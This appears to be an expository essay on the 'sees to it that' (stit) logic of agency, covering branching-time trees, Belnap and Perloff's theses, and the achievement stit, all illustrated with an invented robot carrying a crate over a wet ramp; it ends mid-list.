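# The "sees to it that" form for agency and the outcomes an agent is answerable for

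## Choices among possible futures

The logic of "seeing to it that" is the part of modal logic (the logic of what must or may be the case) that deals with agency. Philosophers and computer scientists use it to analyse agentive sentences, which say that an agent did something rather than that something merely happened. In 1988 the logicians Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff proposed that any agentive sentence can take the form "the agent sees to it that such-and-such". They shortened "sees to it that" to "stit" and defined it in terms of choices among possible futures.

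A robot crosses a wet ramp with a fragile crate, its wheels slip, and the crate breaks. Did the robot break the crate, or was the breakage something that happened to the robot? A full record of how the wheels and crate moved doesn't settle this. The answer also depends on what else the robot could have done at the foot of the ramp, what would have resulted, and how much of the outcome depended on the ramp whatever the robot did. We therefore need to describe all the courses of events that were open at the time and the robot's share in deciding among them.

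### The tree

*Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency* (Belnap 1991) starts from a tree of possible courses of events. Each point in the tree is a moment, meaning everything that is going on at one instant across the whole system being considered. A moment can have several possible futures but only one past. A history is a complete path through the tree, representing one full course the world might take.

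The notation m < m′ means that m is earlier than m′. This order meets four conditions. No moment is earlier than itself. If m < m′ and m′ < m″, then m < m″. If two different moments are both earlier than a third, one of the two is earlier than the other, so the tree does not branch towards the past. Any two different moments are either ordered by < or have some earlier moment in common, so the tree is connected. A history is a set of moments in which any two different moments are ordered by <, and to which no other moment can be added without breaking that condition.

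The tree has no backward branching because its moments are particular events, not states that can recur. "A broken crate lies on the ramp" describes a state, which could come about whether the robot drove fast or slowly. The moment at which this crate lies broken after a fast crossing is different from the moment at which it lies broken after a slow one, however alike they look. Someone who finds the crate may not know how fast the robot drove, but the tree does not represent that uncertainty. Its possibilities are objective, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025) explains.

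Moments are an idealisation, since each one covers all of space at once, a Newtonian idea that does not fit relativity. Belnap and his co-workers thought the approximation worthwhile, and it does no harm for a robot on a ramp. Belnap also built a relativistic variant out of small local events.

### The crate on the ramp

The following example is an invention for this text, with round numbers, and describes no actual trial. At a moment m a robot stands at the foot of a wet ramp with a fragile crate. It can cross fast, cross slowly or wait. Once it has set off it cannot brake or change speed. Part-way across, its wheels either hold or slip, and if they slip the crate falls and breaks. The chance of breakage is 0.2 if the robot crosses fast, 0.05 if it crosses slowly and 0 if it waits. That makes five histories:

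| History | What the robot does at m | The crate one minute later | Chance, given what the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | crosses fast | delivered intact | 0.8 |
| h2 | crosses fast | broken | 0.2 |
| h3 | crosses slowly | delivered intact | 0.95 |
| h4 | crosses slowly | broken | 0.05 |
| h5 | waits | intact, not delivered | 1 |

Strictly speaking, each row stands for a bundle of histories, because the world goes on after the minute is up. Nothing that happens later matters to the example, so each bundle can count as one history. That the robot has three options is also an assumption; whether a machine that runs a program has choices at all is a separate question.

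### Truth at a moment and a history

At m, there is no single answer to whether the crate will be broken a minute later, because it will be on h2 and h4 but not on the other three histories. Belnap therefore follows the logician Richmond Thomason, who evaluated sentences at a pair, written m/h, of a moment and a history that passes through it. "It will be the case that A" is true at m/h just in case A is true at m′/h for some later moment m′ on h. Let B be the sentence "the crate will be broken a minute from now", and D the sentence "the crate will be delivered and intact a minute from now". Then B is true at m/h2 and m/h4, D is true at m/h1 and m/h3, and both are false at m/h5.

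A sentence is settled at m if it is true at m/h for every history h through m. What is settled holds no matter what anyone does or what happens by chance. It is settled at m that the ramp is wet, and everything that happened before m is settled too. Neither B nor its negation is settled at m. It is also not settled that the robot crosses fast, since this is true on h1 and h2 and false on the other histories. If the robot waits, it is settled from then on that the crate will be intact when the minute is up. If the robot sets off, this is not settled until the wheels hold or slip.

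What is possible in this sense depends on the time. At m, it was possible for the crate to be whole at the end of the minute. At the end of h2 the crate is broken, and it is no longer possible for it to be whole at that time. Arthur Prior, the founder of tense logic, complained that philosophers who hear that something could have happened too seldom ask when it could have. The time is essential for judgments about agency because the broken crate is settled once the minute is over, so whatever part the robot had in breaking it must be found in what was still possible earlier.

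Prior favoured a stricter reading of "will", on which "the crate will be broken in a minute" is true at m only if the crate is broken a minute later on every history through m. On this reading, both that sentence and "the crate will be intact in a minute" are false. The reading has some appeal for someone who thinks there are no facts yet about an open future, but it makes "will" mean the same as "will inevitably". To say what an agent brought about, we need both the notion of what happens on a given history and the notion of what happens on all histories through m, and evaluation at m/h distinguishes them.

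The tree is older than its use for agency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Saul Kripke sketched it in a letter to Prior dated 3 September 1958, and Prior developed it formally during the 1960s. Thomason's semantics followed in 1970. So far as Belnap knew, Lennart Åqvist was the first to suggest that trees help explain agency. His papers of 1974 and 1978 used the kind of tree with which game theorists represent the moves of a game. By 1986 Franz von Kutschera had worked out nearly all the ideas about choice on which Belnap's account rests.

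### What a choice is

So far the tree has futures in it and nobody to choose among them. Belnap adds a stock of agents and, for each agent at each moment, a set of possible choices. A choice in this theory is itself a set of histories, namely those that one of the agent's options leaves open. The choices of an agent at m form a partition of the histories through m, which means that every such history belongs to exactly one choice. For the robot at m the partition has three members:

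- cross fast: {h1, h2}
- cross slowly: {h3, h4}
- wait: {h5}

To choose is to confine the course of events to one of these sets. On any given history h, the agent's choice at m is the set that contains h. So the robot makes the same choice at m/h1 and at m/h2, even though one crate arrives and the other does not. The definition depends only on how the available options divide the futures, and does not mention deliberation, purpose or foresight. Belnap leaves open whether any intention accompanies a choice.

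Two histories are undivided at m if they share m and some later moment. Belnap requires each choice at m to contain both of two undivided histories or neither. The idea is that nobody can choose now between futures that divide only later. In the example, h1 and h2 are the same until the wheels hold or slip, so they are undivided at m. The condition therefore excludes {h1}, which might be described as "cross fast and keep your grip", as an option at m. If the robot could brake half-way across, that would also be a choice, but it would belong to the later moment and to a partition of the histories still open there.

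Under this condition, any moment m′ later than m determines which choice the agent made at m. Every history through m′ also passes through m, because the past does not branch. These histories share m′, so they are undivided at m and, by the condition, all lie within a single choice. For example, if m′ is the moment at which the crate lies broken after a fast crossing, the robot's choice at m must have been {h1, h2}.

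The converse does not hold, since histories that divide at m may still belong to the same choice. Suppose the wheels held or slipped at the instant the robot set off. Then h1 and h2 would divide at m, and the condition would no longer forbid a partition that separates them. But the robot would have no more control over its grip than before, so the right partition would still put the two histories together. The condition excludes only some impossible powers, and we need to know about the particular agent to say which powers it has.

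An agent may also have only one option at a moment, which contains every history that passes through that moment. Belnap calls such a choice vacuous and remarks that we are certainly in this position when asleep, and perhaps most of the time. The robot is in this position half-way across the ramp. It can no longer brake, so its one option contains both the history on which the wheels hold and the history on which they slip. Both are still possible at that moment, but the robot can't affect which one occurs.

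When several agents choose at the same moment, Belnap requires that the choices in every combination, one from each agent, have at least one history in common. This condition is called the independence of agents, and some later writers dispute it.

### What a choice leaves open

The environment matters because a choice may contain several histories, and the agent who makes it has no say over which of them comes about. In Belnap's first picture of an agent at a moment of choice, for example, the agent has three options, one of which leaves three outcomes possible and another of which leaves two. Likewise, the robot can exclude h3, h4 and h5 by crossing fast, but it has no option at m that guarantees h1.

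Belnap allows us to say that the rest is up to Nature, but objects to treating Nature as literally another agent with choices of its own. Doing so can make the mathematics easier, but every fork in the tree would then count as somebody's choice, and a slip of the wheels would count as an act of the ramp. If Nature is not treated as an agent, some things in the tree can come about through nobody's choice, and the question about the crate is still worth asking.

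All of this assumes that the forks are real. If there were only one history, every agent would have a vacuous choice at every moment, and no one would decide anything in the theory's sense. Branching can also be missing from only part of the tree. If the friction of the ramp and the load on the wheels already determine at m what will happen at each speed, then crossing fast contains a single history, either h1 or h2, and the figure of 0.2 reflects only the engineers' ignorance about the ramp. This may well be true of many real ramps. But the example stipulates that at m it is objectively open whether a crossing at either speed will end in a slip, and the analysis of the crate depends on this.

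The chances in the table are also an addition to the tree, which contains no numbers. Each is the chance of a history given a choice. The example does not specify how likely the robot is to drive fast, so there is no overall chance at m that the crate will break. A theory based only on which histories each choice contains cannot use these chances. Breakage is four times as likely at the higher speed, but the two crossings look the same in the bare tree, since each has one history on which the crate breaks and one on which it arrives whole. The robot can rule out a broken crate only by waiting, which also rules out delivery.

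## One form for every sentence about what an agent did

People ask whether a robot broke a crate, whether it was told to wait, and whether it could have delivered the crate whole. To apply the tree of choices to such questions, we need to write sentences about what an agent does in a form that connects them with choices. Belnap and Perloff's *Seeing To it That* (1990), a reprint of their 1988 paper, starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin's remark that "doing an action" is a stand-in for almost any verb with a personal subject. Austin had studied action by collecting the excuses that people offer in daily life and in court. Belnap and Perloff wanted to go further, and proposed adding to the language a class of sentences simple enough in structure to reason about exactly.

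The notation is [a stit: Q], for "agent a sees to it that Q". The sentence Q is called the complement.

### Five claims

Belnap restates the proposal as five theses. According to one of them, the stit complement thesis, [a stit: Q] is grammatical and meaningful, "though perhaps silly", for any sentence Q. The complement Q may report an action, as in "Ophelia saw to it that she got herself to a nunnery", or not, as in "Ophelia saw to it that she had flowers in her hair". Even "the robot sees to it that two and two make four" is meaningful, though Belnap counts it as false. Chellas (1992), in *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency*, accepts the thesis and applies it to the awkward sentence "John sees to it (now) that yesterday Joan took out the trash". He refuses to dismiss such sentences as ungrammatical and expects a theory of agency to explain what they mean.

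According to the agentiveness of stit thesis, [a stit: Q] is agentive in a whatever the complement Q is. "The ramp was dry" reports no action, but "the foreman saw to it that the ramp was dry" means that the foreman did something. Similarly, "the foreman saw to it that the robot was switched off" is agentive in the foreman and not in the robot.

Under the stit paraphrase thesis, a sentence Q is agentive in a just in case Q can be paraphrased as [a stit: Q]. "Ann opened the valve" passes this test because we can also say "Ann saw to it that she opened the valve". "Ann inherited a house" fails, although Ann is the subject of an active verb. The complement has to be the whole of Q, because a complement that gives only the result can change the meaning. "Ann saw to it that the valve was open" could be true if the valve had been open all along and Ann had stopped a colleague from closing it.

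The restricted complement thesis is about larger sentences that contain agentive ones. Belnap claims that each of these constructions must take an agentive complement:

- commands ("Jones, butter the toast!")
- obligations, prohibitions and permissions ("Ann is obliged to lock the gate")
- ability, power and "could have done" ("the robot can lift the crate")
- requests, invitations, demands, plans, intentions, promises and many others ("Ann promised to ring")

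He holds that this is true even when the complement doesn't look agentive. For example, "Be at the gate by noon" commands the hearer to see to it that they are there by then, although it appears to command a location.

Finally, the stit normal form thesis is that in studying all these constructions, "nothing except confusion is lost" if we let their complements be any stit sentence and nothing else. So "Ann is obliged to lock the gate" becomes "Ann is obliged to see to it that she locks the gate". In Belnap's view, a theory of obligation is complete if it covers every case of this form, and wrong if it allows any other kind of complement.

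### Does the normal form follow?

Belnap presents the last thesis as an easy consequence of the two before it:

1. Commands, obligations, abilities, promises and the rest take only agentive complements.
2. A sentence is agentive in a just in case it is equivalent to its paraphrase with "a sees to it that".
3. So, in studying those constructions, we can confine ourselves to stit complements.

The step to 3 also assumes that we can swap equivalent sentences inside the larger construction. This seems harmless for obligation and ability. It is less obviously so for promises and intentions, since someone who has never noticed that two things are equivalent can intend one without intending the other. The risk is small, because Belnap asks for "strong" equivalence in the paraphrase thesis and the paraphrase repeats the original sentence in full.

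The first premise has some apparent counterexamples. "The ramp can bear two tonnes" has no agent, but it reports a capacity of the ramp rather than an ability in the relevant sense. "The foreman intends that the crate arrive dry" has a complement about a crate, but it naturally expands to "The foreman intends to see to it that the crate arrives dry". The expansion captures the difference between intending and hoping, because the foreman can hope for a dry crate even when nothing he does will make any difference. "The crate ought to be dry by now" is a more difficult case. Deontic logicians, who study the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, call this an impersonal ought, or "ought to be". Belnap suspects that there is no such thing, and in any case restricts his claim to what agents ought to do. The restriction protects the premise but makes it less informative, because if "obligation"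 already means what an agent ought to do, its complement naturally says what the agent does.

The argument depends more on the second premise. Chellas proved a special case of it. In Belnap and Perloff's original theory, [a stit: Q] is equivalent to [a stit: [a stit: Q]], so every sentence already in stit form passes the test. This doesn't tell us whether "butters" and "breaks" pass. To find out, we have to compare what speakers would say with the definition of stit, which requires, roughly, that an earlier choice of the agent's guaranteed the outcome and that the outcome was not bound to hold anyway. Suppose the robot crosses the ramp fast, slips and drops the crate. Many people would say that the robot broke the crate, and would mean it as a report of something the robot did. But crossing fast did not guarantee that the crate would break. Either these speakers are right, in which case stit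 sentences attribute too little and the second premise fails for one of the most common kinds of agentive sentence, or "the robot broke the crate" was not agentive on this occasion.

### Ill-formed questions about obligation

Belnap's best evidence for the form is what it does to some standard questions of deontic logic. One of them is how obligation behaves with "and". If P is obligatory and Q is obligatory, is "P and Q" obligatory? Belnap calls the question ill-formed, at least on the surface, because P and Q stand for any sentences at all, whereas obligations take only stit complements. We first need to know whether two stit sentences joined by "and" amount to a single stit sentence, and what the complement of that sentence would be. He offers two candidates:

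- Is "[a stit: P] and [a stit: Q]" equivalent to [a stit: P and Q]?
- Is it equivalent to [a stit: [a stit: P] and [a stit: Q]]?

Belnap leaves both as exercises, and Chellas's results for the original theory are enough to solve them. The answer to the first is no. An agent who sees to P and sees to Q also sees to their conjunction, but an agent can see to a conjunction without seeing to each conjunct, because it may have had no influence on one of them. For example, if the robot waits at the foot of the ramp, it sees to it that the crate is unbroken and the ramp was wet when it arrived, but it doesn't see to it that the ramp was wet.

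Two stit sentences about the same agent, joined by "and", are equivalent to a single stit sentence. Suppose that a sees to P and sees to Q. By the special case of the paraphrase thesis, a sees to it that a sees to P, and likewise for Q. Since an agent who sees to two things sees to their conjunction, a sees to it that both stit sentences hold. Conversely, if a sees to it that both hold, then both are true, because whatever an agent sees to is the case. The conjunction can therefore be the complement of "ought", and we can ask whether an agent with two obligations is also obliged to fulfil both. That question can't be settled by the logic of stit alone, because it is about obligation, and people who believe in genuine conflicts of duty will answer it differently from people who don't.

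Chellas is unhappy that seeing to a conjunction does not imply seeing to each conjunct. In Belnap's example, someone who sees to it that an injured man is bandaged does not thereby see to it that anyone is injured. This is a variant of the Good Samaritan paradox, in which a duty to help the victim of an injury seems to imply a duty that there be a victim. Chellas replies that Belnap has misread the English. The sentence means that there is an injured man and I see to it that he is bandaged, so the injury is not part of what I see to. He adds that if I see to it that Alphonse is in Alabama and Betty buys a brick, surely I see to each. The first reply works for the injured man, but the wet ramp example has no phrase like "an injured man" to move out of the complement. In the case of Alphonse and Betty, we naturally assume that I had a say in both matters. Chellas concedes that he has no strong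 arguments for his principle, only that its instances in ordinary language sound true.

Another standard question is whether permission distributes over "or". Suppose the robot has to leave a room by the left door or the right door, and its choice determines which. If it goes left, it sees to it that it goes left, and similarly for the right. So "the robot sees to it that it goes left or sees to it that it goes right" was bound to be true, which means the robot doesn't see to it that this disjunction is true. The disjunction is therefore not equivalent to its own stit paraphrase. By Chellas's result, any sentence equivalent to a stit sentence is equivalent to its own stit paraphrase, so the disjunction is not equivalent to any stit sentence, and on Belnap's view it cannot be what a permission permits. We can still ask whether the robot may see to it that it goes left and whether it may see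 to it that it goes right.

Deontic logicians also ask whether prohibition is the same as an obligation not to do something. The negation of a stit sentence is generally not a stit sentence. Belnap remarks that you did not see to it that the moon hung high last night, but you did not see to your "failure" to do so either. An obligation needs a stit sentence as its complement, so we have to replace "obliged not to see to it that Q" with something else. For example, "the robot must not break the crate" might mean that the robot is obliged to see to it that the crate does not break, which it can do only by waiting. Or it might mean that the robot is obliged to see to it that it does not see to it that the crate breaks. If the robot can also drive off the side of the ramp, which is certain to break the crate, then it meets the second obligation by crossing fast, even if its wheels slip and the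 crate breaks. The phrase "obliged not to" does not distinguish these two obligations, so anyone who issues the prohibition needs to know which one they want.

### Davidson's events

When Belnap and Perloff wrote, the dominant account of action sentences was a different one, the philosopher Donald Davidson's 1967 proposal that such sentences report events. Pietroski illustrates it in *Actions, Adjuncts, and Agency* (1998) with "Booth shot Lincoln with a pistol on April 13, 1865". In Davidson's analysis, this means that there was an event that was a shooting of Lincoln by Booth, was done with a pistol, and took place on that date. The sentence implies "Booth shot Lincoln with a pistol", which in turn implies "Booth shot Lincoln". The analysis explains these inferences, since each one only drops a conjunct, and the explanation works for any number of adverbs and phrases like "with a knife".

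It also creates a puzzle about counting. Booth pulled the trigger with his finger, not with a pistol, but he shot Lincoln with a pistol, not with his finger. So the pulling and the shooting have different properties and must be two events, although Davidson, with good reason, wanted to say that Booth performed a single action. Pietroski resolves the puzzle by treating the pulling and the shooting as complex events that share an action as a part. The puzzle doesn't arise for stit sentences, because they don't refer to actions. One choice can make both "Booth saw to it that the trigger was pulled" and "Booth saw to it that Lincoln was shot" true.

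Belnap complains that Davidson set out to explain only how the meaning of an action sentence depends on its parts, when we also need to know how the meaning of a larger sentence depends on the action sentence inside it. In "Jones refrained from buttering the toast" or "Mary demanded that Jones butter the toast", it matters that the embedded sentence is agentive, and who the agent is. Part of the trouble, Belnap says, is that "propositions and sentences have negations, but actions and events do not", so there is no event of Jones's not buttering the toast for "refrained" to pick out. Davidson did come to an embedding construction at the end of the same paper, where he suggested "it was intentional of x that p", in which p states that x did something. Belnap points out that this suggestion makes no real use of the events that were the point of the paper.

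Belnap goes too far when he says that the event analysis has contributed nothing to our understanding of how agentive sentences embed. Perception reports are a counterexample. On an analysis that Pietroski takes from work published in 1983, "Nora heard Fido bark" means that there was a hearing by Nora of a barking by Fido. This explains why "Nora heard Fido bark in her apartment" is ambiguous, since the apartment can be where Nora heard the barking or where Fido barked. The event analysis suits these reports because what Nora heard was an event. Commands, obligations and refrainings are different because they concern conduct that may never take place, so there may be no event to refer to.

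We can also combine the two approaches, because the complement of a stit sentence can be any sentence, including one that we analyse in Davidson's way.

### Before 1988

The idea that "does" can be followed by a whole sentence goes back to Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 analysed the Latin verb *facere*, "to do", in terms of four forms: x does so that p, x does so that not-p, and the negations of these two. Segerberg, in *Getting Started*, a history of the logic of action, shows that the forms fit a square of opposition if we assume only that nobody both does so that p and does so that not-p. Anselm also noticed that people blur the difference between bringing something about and failing to prevent it. They say someone "does so that there are evils" when it would be more accurate to say that he does not do so that there are none.

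Belnap counts Anselm as the first modal logician of agency, but Uckelman (2009), in *Anselm's logic of agency*, argues that stit theory cannot correctly characterise Anselm's view. Anselm held that *facere* ("to do") can stand in for every verb, so "he is in church" and "he owes much money" are proper answers to "what is he doing?" He also held that every cause does something, whether or not it is a person, so on his account the wet ramp does something to the crate. Belnap and Perloff's paraphrase test is meant to separate agentive sentences from the others, whereas Anselm's *facere* covers both.

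The modern work began with law and ethics. In 1957 Stig Kanger wrote a legal claim as "Ought (Y sees to it that F(X, Y))", without commenting on the phrase "sees to it that". As Segerberg recounts, he later distinguished several kinds of rights by combining that phrase with "it shall be that" and negation. If I own a field, I have a claim against my neighbour if it shall be that he sees to it that the field stays open. I have an immunity if it shall be that he does *not* see to it that the field does not stay open. The second formula embeds a negated stit sentence, which the restricted complement thesis forbids. Belnap could answer that "it shall be that" is an impersonal ought and so outside the thesis, or he could rewrite the immunity as a duty to refrain. But a neighbour who never had the means to build on the field respects my immunity without having refrained from anything. The immunity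 seems to be a real legal relation, and Kanger's formula describes it better than the rewritten one. There is therefore reason to keep the impersonal ought, which Belnap would rather do without.

As far as Belnap knew, Alan Ross Anderson was the first to give agency its own form of expression, separate from "ought". His 1962 form, M(x, p, y), means roughly "x does p to y". He saw that doing not-p implies not doing p, and that the reverse does not hold. But he gave no semantics, and his form always includes someone to whom the thing is done.

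From 1963 on, Georg Henrik von Wright described action as interference with the course of nature. In his account, an agent has opened a window only if the window was closed, is now open, and would have stayed closed if the agent had not interfered. This let him distinguish producing a state from sustaining one that already holds but would otherwise have vanished. Segerberg tried to turn this account into a formal semantics and met a difficulty about causation. An agent has produced a state only if it came about because of what the agent did. Comparing how things were before, how they are after, and how they would have been otherwise does not guarantee this when someone else was acting too.

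Brian Chellas gave the first explicit semantics for "sees to it that" in his 1969 book on imperatives. There "a sees to it that Q" is true when Q is true at all the worlds "under the control of" or responsive to the action of a. Several logicians followed with similar relations between worlds, but Belnap objected that nobody had made clear what these relations were supposed to be. Chellas replied in 1992 that Belnap and Perloff's own operator can be defined with such relations if some operators for time are added, so their break with the earlier tradition was smaller than they thought. He is right about the mathematics, but "h and h′ belong to the same choice" is a much better guide to what to put in a model of a particular robot than "h′ is under the robot's control". In *Stit and the language of agency*, Perloff (1991) defends the form by comparing it with the proposals of von Wright and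 others who treated agency as a modality.

### What the form leaves out

An obvious complaint is that "sees to it that" is the wrong English phrase. "The manager saw to it that the floor was swept" suggests that the manager intended this and probably that someone else did the sweeping. Nobody says that a guest who accidentally knocks over a glass saw to it that the glass fell.

Belnap would reply that stit is a technical term. He explains it through the idea that a prior choice guarantees a present fact, and neither this explanation nor his account of choice mentions intention. This reply removes the complaint, but it weakens the paraphrase thesis as a test. If we decide whether a sentence is agentive by whether "sees to it that" sounds right, we will hear a suggestion of intent. We will reject "Ann saw to it that she woke the baby" when Ann slammed a door without thinking, even if the slam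 was certain to wake the baby. To get the result the theory requires, we have to consult the definition instead of the phrase. The thesis then becomes a proposal about how to classify sentences, to be judged by how well the classification works.

One could instead build purpose into the form. Frederic Fitch did something like this in 1963, when he defined "does A" to mean, roughly, that the agent strives for A, perhaps along with something else, and that the striving causes A. On that definition, Ann did not wake the baby. This is a bad result for a theory of which outcomes belong to an agent, since people are often asked to account for things they never aimed at. It seems better to leave intention out of the form and add it when a question requires it.

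Another complaint is that the form leaves out how the agent acted. *Action theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard 2018) divides logics of action into those that identify an action with its result, including stit, and those that also represent the means. A robot that sets a crate down gently and one that drops it from a safe height both see to it that an unbroken crate is on the floor. The complement thesis partly answers this complaint, because we can write "the robot saw to it that it set the crate down gently". But stit doesn't help explain why "it set the crate down gently" implies "it set the crate down". For that we still need Davidson's analysis, or something similar, inside the complement.

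A more serious difficulty is that we sometimes need names for actions. Stit is attractive partly because it lets us leave open what an action is and say only which outcomes a choice guarantees. In simple cases those outcomes are enough to identify the choice, but on the ramp, crossing fast and crossing slowly leave the same outcomes open. If the only sentences available describe the crate at the end of the minute, we can't say which of the two the robot did. We might add a substitute, such as "the crate is more than half-way across after ten seconds", but each case would need a new one, and in larger models a suitable one is often hard to find. It is simpler to add "the robot crosses fast", which amounts to naming the action.

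Names are even harder to avoid when there is more than one occasion. Each choice belongs to one moment, so if the robot crosses fast today and again tomorrow, it makes two choices. A rule such as "never cross a wet ramp fast" is about what those choices have in common, but nothing in the tree marks them as instances of the same thing.

The natural remedy is to add action types, so that choices at different moments can be instances of the same type. The logicians John Horty and Eric Pacuit extended stit in this way in 2017. With types in the model, "crosses fast" can pick out {h1, h2} at the foot of this ramp and some other set of histories at the foot of the next. This makes the theory less simple, because the tree doesn't determine which choices belong to the same type. Someone has to classify them, including choices at moments on different branches, which can never both occur. For a robot,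 the list of commands its controller accepts is a reasonable place to start. People don't come with such a list, and if one person signals a turn with an arm and another with a lamp, whether they have performed the same type of action depends on what we want the types for.

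## When a present fact is due to an earlier choice

The original definition of "sees to it that" traces a present fact back to an earlier choice. It therefore suits questions like who broke a crate, which people ask when the crate is already broken and no new choice can change that. Belnap calls this reading the achievement stit when he needs to distinguish it from one in which the choice and the sentence belong to the same moment.

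### The two conditions

On this definition, [a stit: Q] is false if Q was bound to hold now whatever a chose, so we have to know which moments on other histories count as "now". Belnap therefore divides the moments of the tree into instants, each made up of alternative ways of filling the same time. Each instant contains exactly one moment from every history, and the instants come in the same order on all histories. For the crate, the instant one minute after m has five members, n1 to n5, one on each of the histories h1 to h5. Müller, in *On the Formal Structure of Continuous Action*, describes belonging to the same instant as a relation of "same clock time" across histories. The tree's order of earlier and later does not determine that relation, so the achievement stit needs it as an extra assumption.

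Let n be the present moment and w an earlier one. Belnap calls two moments of the same instant choice-equivalent for a at w if the same choice of a's at w leads to both. Nothing that a can choose at w separates them. Then [a stit: Q] is true at n just in case some moment w earlier than n meets two conditions:

- Positive condition: Q is settled true at every moment that is choice-equivalent to n for a at w.
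- Negative condition: Q is not settled true at some moment that belongs to the same instant as n and comes after w.

The moment w is the witness, and the moment at which Q fails is the counter. This is the 1991 wording. The informal account in the 1988 paper misstated the positive condition. Belnap acknowledges the error, thanks W. Edelberg for noticing it, and asks readers to ignore that account. The 1990 reprint, *Seeing To it That*, corrects the account, and *In the realm of agents* (Belnap and Perloff 1993) gives an equivalent definition that mentions histories less.

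The conditions say "settled true" because Q may be about the future. Chellas proved that requiring only plain truth is equivalent. No choice at w separates histories that share a later moment, so if Q is true on every history in the choice, it is true on every history through each moment the choice leads to. Nobody, therefore, has yet seen to anything that is still open.

The comparison at a single instant matters when a choice affects only how soon something happens. Suppose that the ramp is dry, the wheels always hold, and the robot must choose whether to cross in thirty seconds or two minutes. If it chooses thirty seconds, then after one minute it has seen to it that the crate is across, because after the other choice the crate would still be on the ramp. After three minutes there is no counter left, because the crate would be across by then in either case. The robot has therefore not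 seen to it that the crate is across, although it has seen to it that the crate arrived within a minute.

### The crate a minute later

In the wet ramp example, suppose the robot waited. Its choice at m was {h5}, so the only moment choice-equivalent to n5 is n5 itself, where the crate is intact. At n2 the crate is broken. The robot therefore saw to it that the crate is intact, with m as the witness and either n2 or n4 as a counter. It also saw to it that the crate is still at the foot of the ramp, with n1 as a counter, so the missed delivery is due to the same choice.

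Suppose the robot crossed fast and the wheels held, so we are at n1 and the crate has arrived whole. The robot chose {h1, h2} at m, so n2 is choice-equivalent to n1. The crate is broken at n2, so the positive condition fails, and the robot did not see to it that the crate was delivered. If the wheels slipped, we are at n2, and the robot did not see to the breakage either, because the crate is whole at n1.

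No moment other than m can be the witness. All five histories run through m, so any choice the robot made before m left all five open. Once the robot has set off, it has only one option at each moment, and such a moment is never a witness. Every later moment of the instant is then choice-equivalent to the present one, so the positive condition requires Q to hold at all of them, while the negative condition requires it to fail at one. Whether the crossing was fast or slow, neither the delivery nor the breakage is due to any choice of the robot's.

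The robot that crossed fast did see to it that the crate has either arrived whole or broken, since that is true at n1 and n2 and false at n5. But it saw to neither half of this disjunction. On the achievement reading, an agent can ensure that one of two things happens without bringing about the one that does.

The negative condition requires only that the crate might have broken if the robot had chosen differently, not that it would have. A slow crossing would have delivered the crate whole in nineteen cases out of twenty, yet the robot that waits gets full credit for the intact crate. It would get the same credit if the risk of a slow crossing had been one in a million. But the robot that crosses fast, taking a risk of one in five, is not the agent of the breakage at all, and would not be even if the risk were 0.999. Blame that varies with the risk taken would have to come from something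 other than this definition.

### What follows from seeing to something

If an agent sees to something, it is true, because n is choice-equivalent to itself and so the positive condition applies to n. Therefore no agent sees to anything impossible, and no two agents see to contradictory things at the same moment of the tree.

If a sees to it that Q, then a also sees to it that a sees to it that Q. Suppose that w is the witness for [a stit: Q] at n. At every moment choice-equivalent to n, Q holds and w is again a witness with the same counter, so [a stit: Q] holds at all of them. At the counter, Q is not settled true, so [a stit: Q] is false there. Therefore [a stit: [a stit: Q]] meets both conditions at n, with w as its witness.

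If a sees to P and sees to Q, then a sees to "P and Q", even if P and Q have different witnesses. Suppose a robot picked the red crate from a stack at nine and kept it off the wet ramp at ten. Both witnesses are in the past of the present moment, so one is earlier than the other. All histories through the later witness belong to a single choice at the earlier one, so by ten it is guaranteed that the crate at the foot of the ramp is red. The choice at ten also guarantees that it is intact. The counter for "it is intact" is also a counter for "it is red and intact", so the witness for the conjunction is the choice at ten.

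Agents do not see to all the consequences of what they see to. Belnap's case of the injured man shows how the negative condition explains this. A nurse finds an injured man at moment w and bandages him, so at moment n there is an injured man who is bandaged. If she had walked past, he would now be unbandaged. She could have done so, which supplies a counter, so she saw to it that an injured man is bandaged. But "there is an injured man" has no counter, because he would be injured now whatever she did at w. She therefore did not see to that, although it follows logically from what she did see to. This assumes that she had no part in the injury. If she had run him over an hour earlier by a choice that was certain to injure him, that choice would be the witness for his being injured, and the bandaging would have its own later witness. The analysis gives the right answer in both versions without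 a special rule for injuries.

Suppose that a sees to P with witness w, and that Q follows from P. Then Q holds at every moment choice-equivalent to n. If Q fails somewhere else in the instant after w, a also sees to Q with the same witness. So a can fail to see to Q only if Q was already bound to hold when a made the choice. For the same reason, as Chellas notes, an agent who sees to a conjunction always sees to at least one of its parts. The conjunction is false at the counter, so one of its parts is false there, and w is a witness for that part.

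Using characters from *The Three Musketeers*, Belnap and Perloff conclude that Cardinal Richelieu cannot see to it both that Monsieur Bonacieux disappears and that he himself did not see to the disappearance. He can only arrange for people to say that he didn't. An agent can leave an outcome to chance or to somebody else, but then has not guaranteed it.

### Only one witness

A true stit sentence has exactly one witness, setting aside for now the cases that need a series of choices. Chellas proves this as follows. Suppose that w and v both witness [a stit: Q] at n. Both are earlier than n, so if they are different, one is earlier than the other. Let w be the earlier one.

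1. All histories through v belong to a single choice of a's at w, the one that leads to n, because no choice separates undivided histories.
2. By the positive condition for w, Q holds at every moment of the present instant that comes after v.
3. So v has no counter, and is not a witness after all.

The proof also works if w is a witness for one agent and v for another. Once somebody's choice has guaranteed an outcome, the outcome cannot be due to any later choice, whoever makes it. Suppose the robot waits and the foreman then locks the gate to the ramp. If waiting made it certain that the crate would be intact, locking the gate contributed nothing to that outcome. But the intact crate may be due to the foreman if the robot could still have set off, since its waiting did not then guarantee that the crate would be intact.

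Chellas suspects that uniqueness will make some readers uneasy, since it seems to mean that an agent can't later overturn its own choice. But an agent can reconsider as long as it still has options that might lead elsewhere. In that case, the earlier choice did not guarantee the outcome, so it was never the witness, which comes at a later moment.

The order of witnesses also explains an odd fact that Belnap credits to Anil Gupta. Suppose a sees to it that P, and sees to it that if P then Q (where "if P then Q" means only that P is not true without Q). Whether a sees to it that Q depends on which choice came first.

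Take a robot that has to deliver a crate from an open yard. At nine it can set the gate to lock if rain starts, or leave the gate open in any weather. It may rain between nine and ten, and if it does the crate gets wet. At ten the robot can deliver the crate, provided that the gate is open. On the actual history the robot sets the lock at nine, no rain falls, and it delivers the crate at ten. At eleven we can say the following:

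- The robot saw to it that the crate has been delivered. The witness is the choice at ten, when it could have left the crate in the yard.
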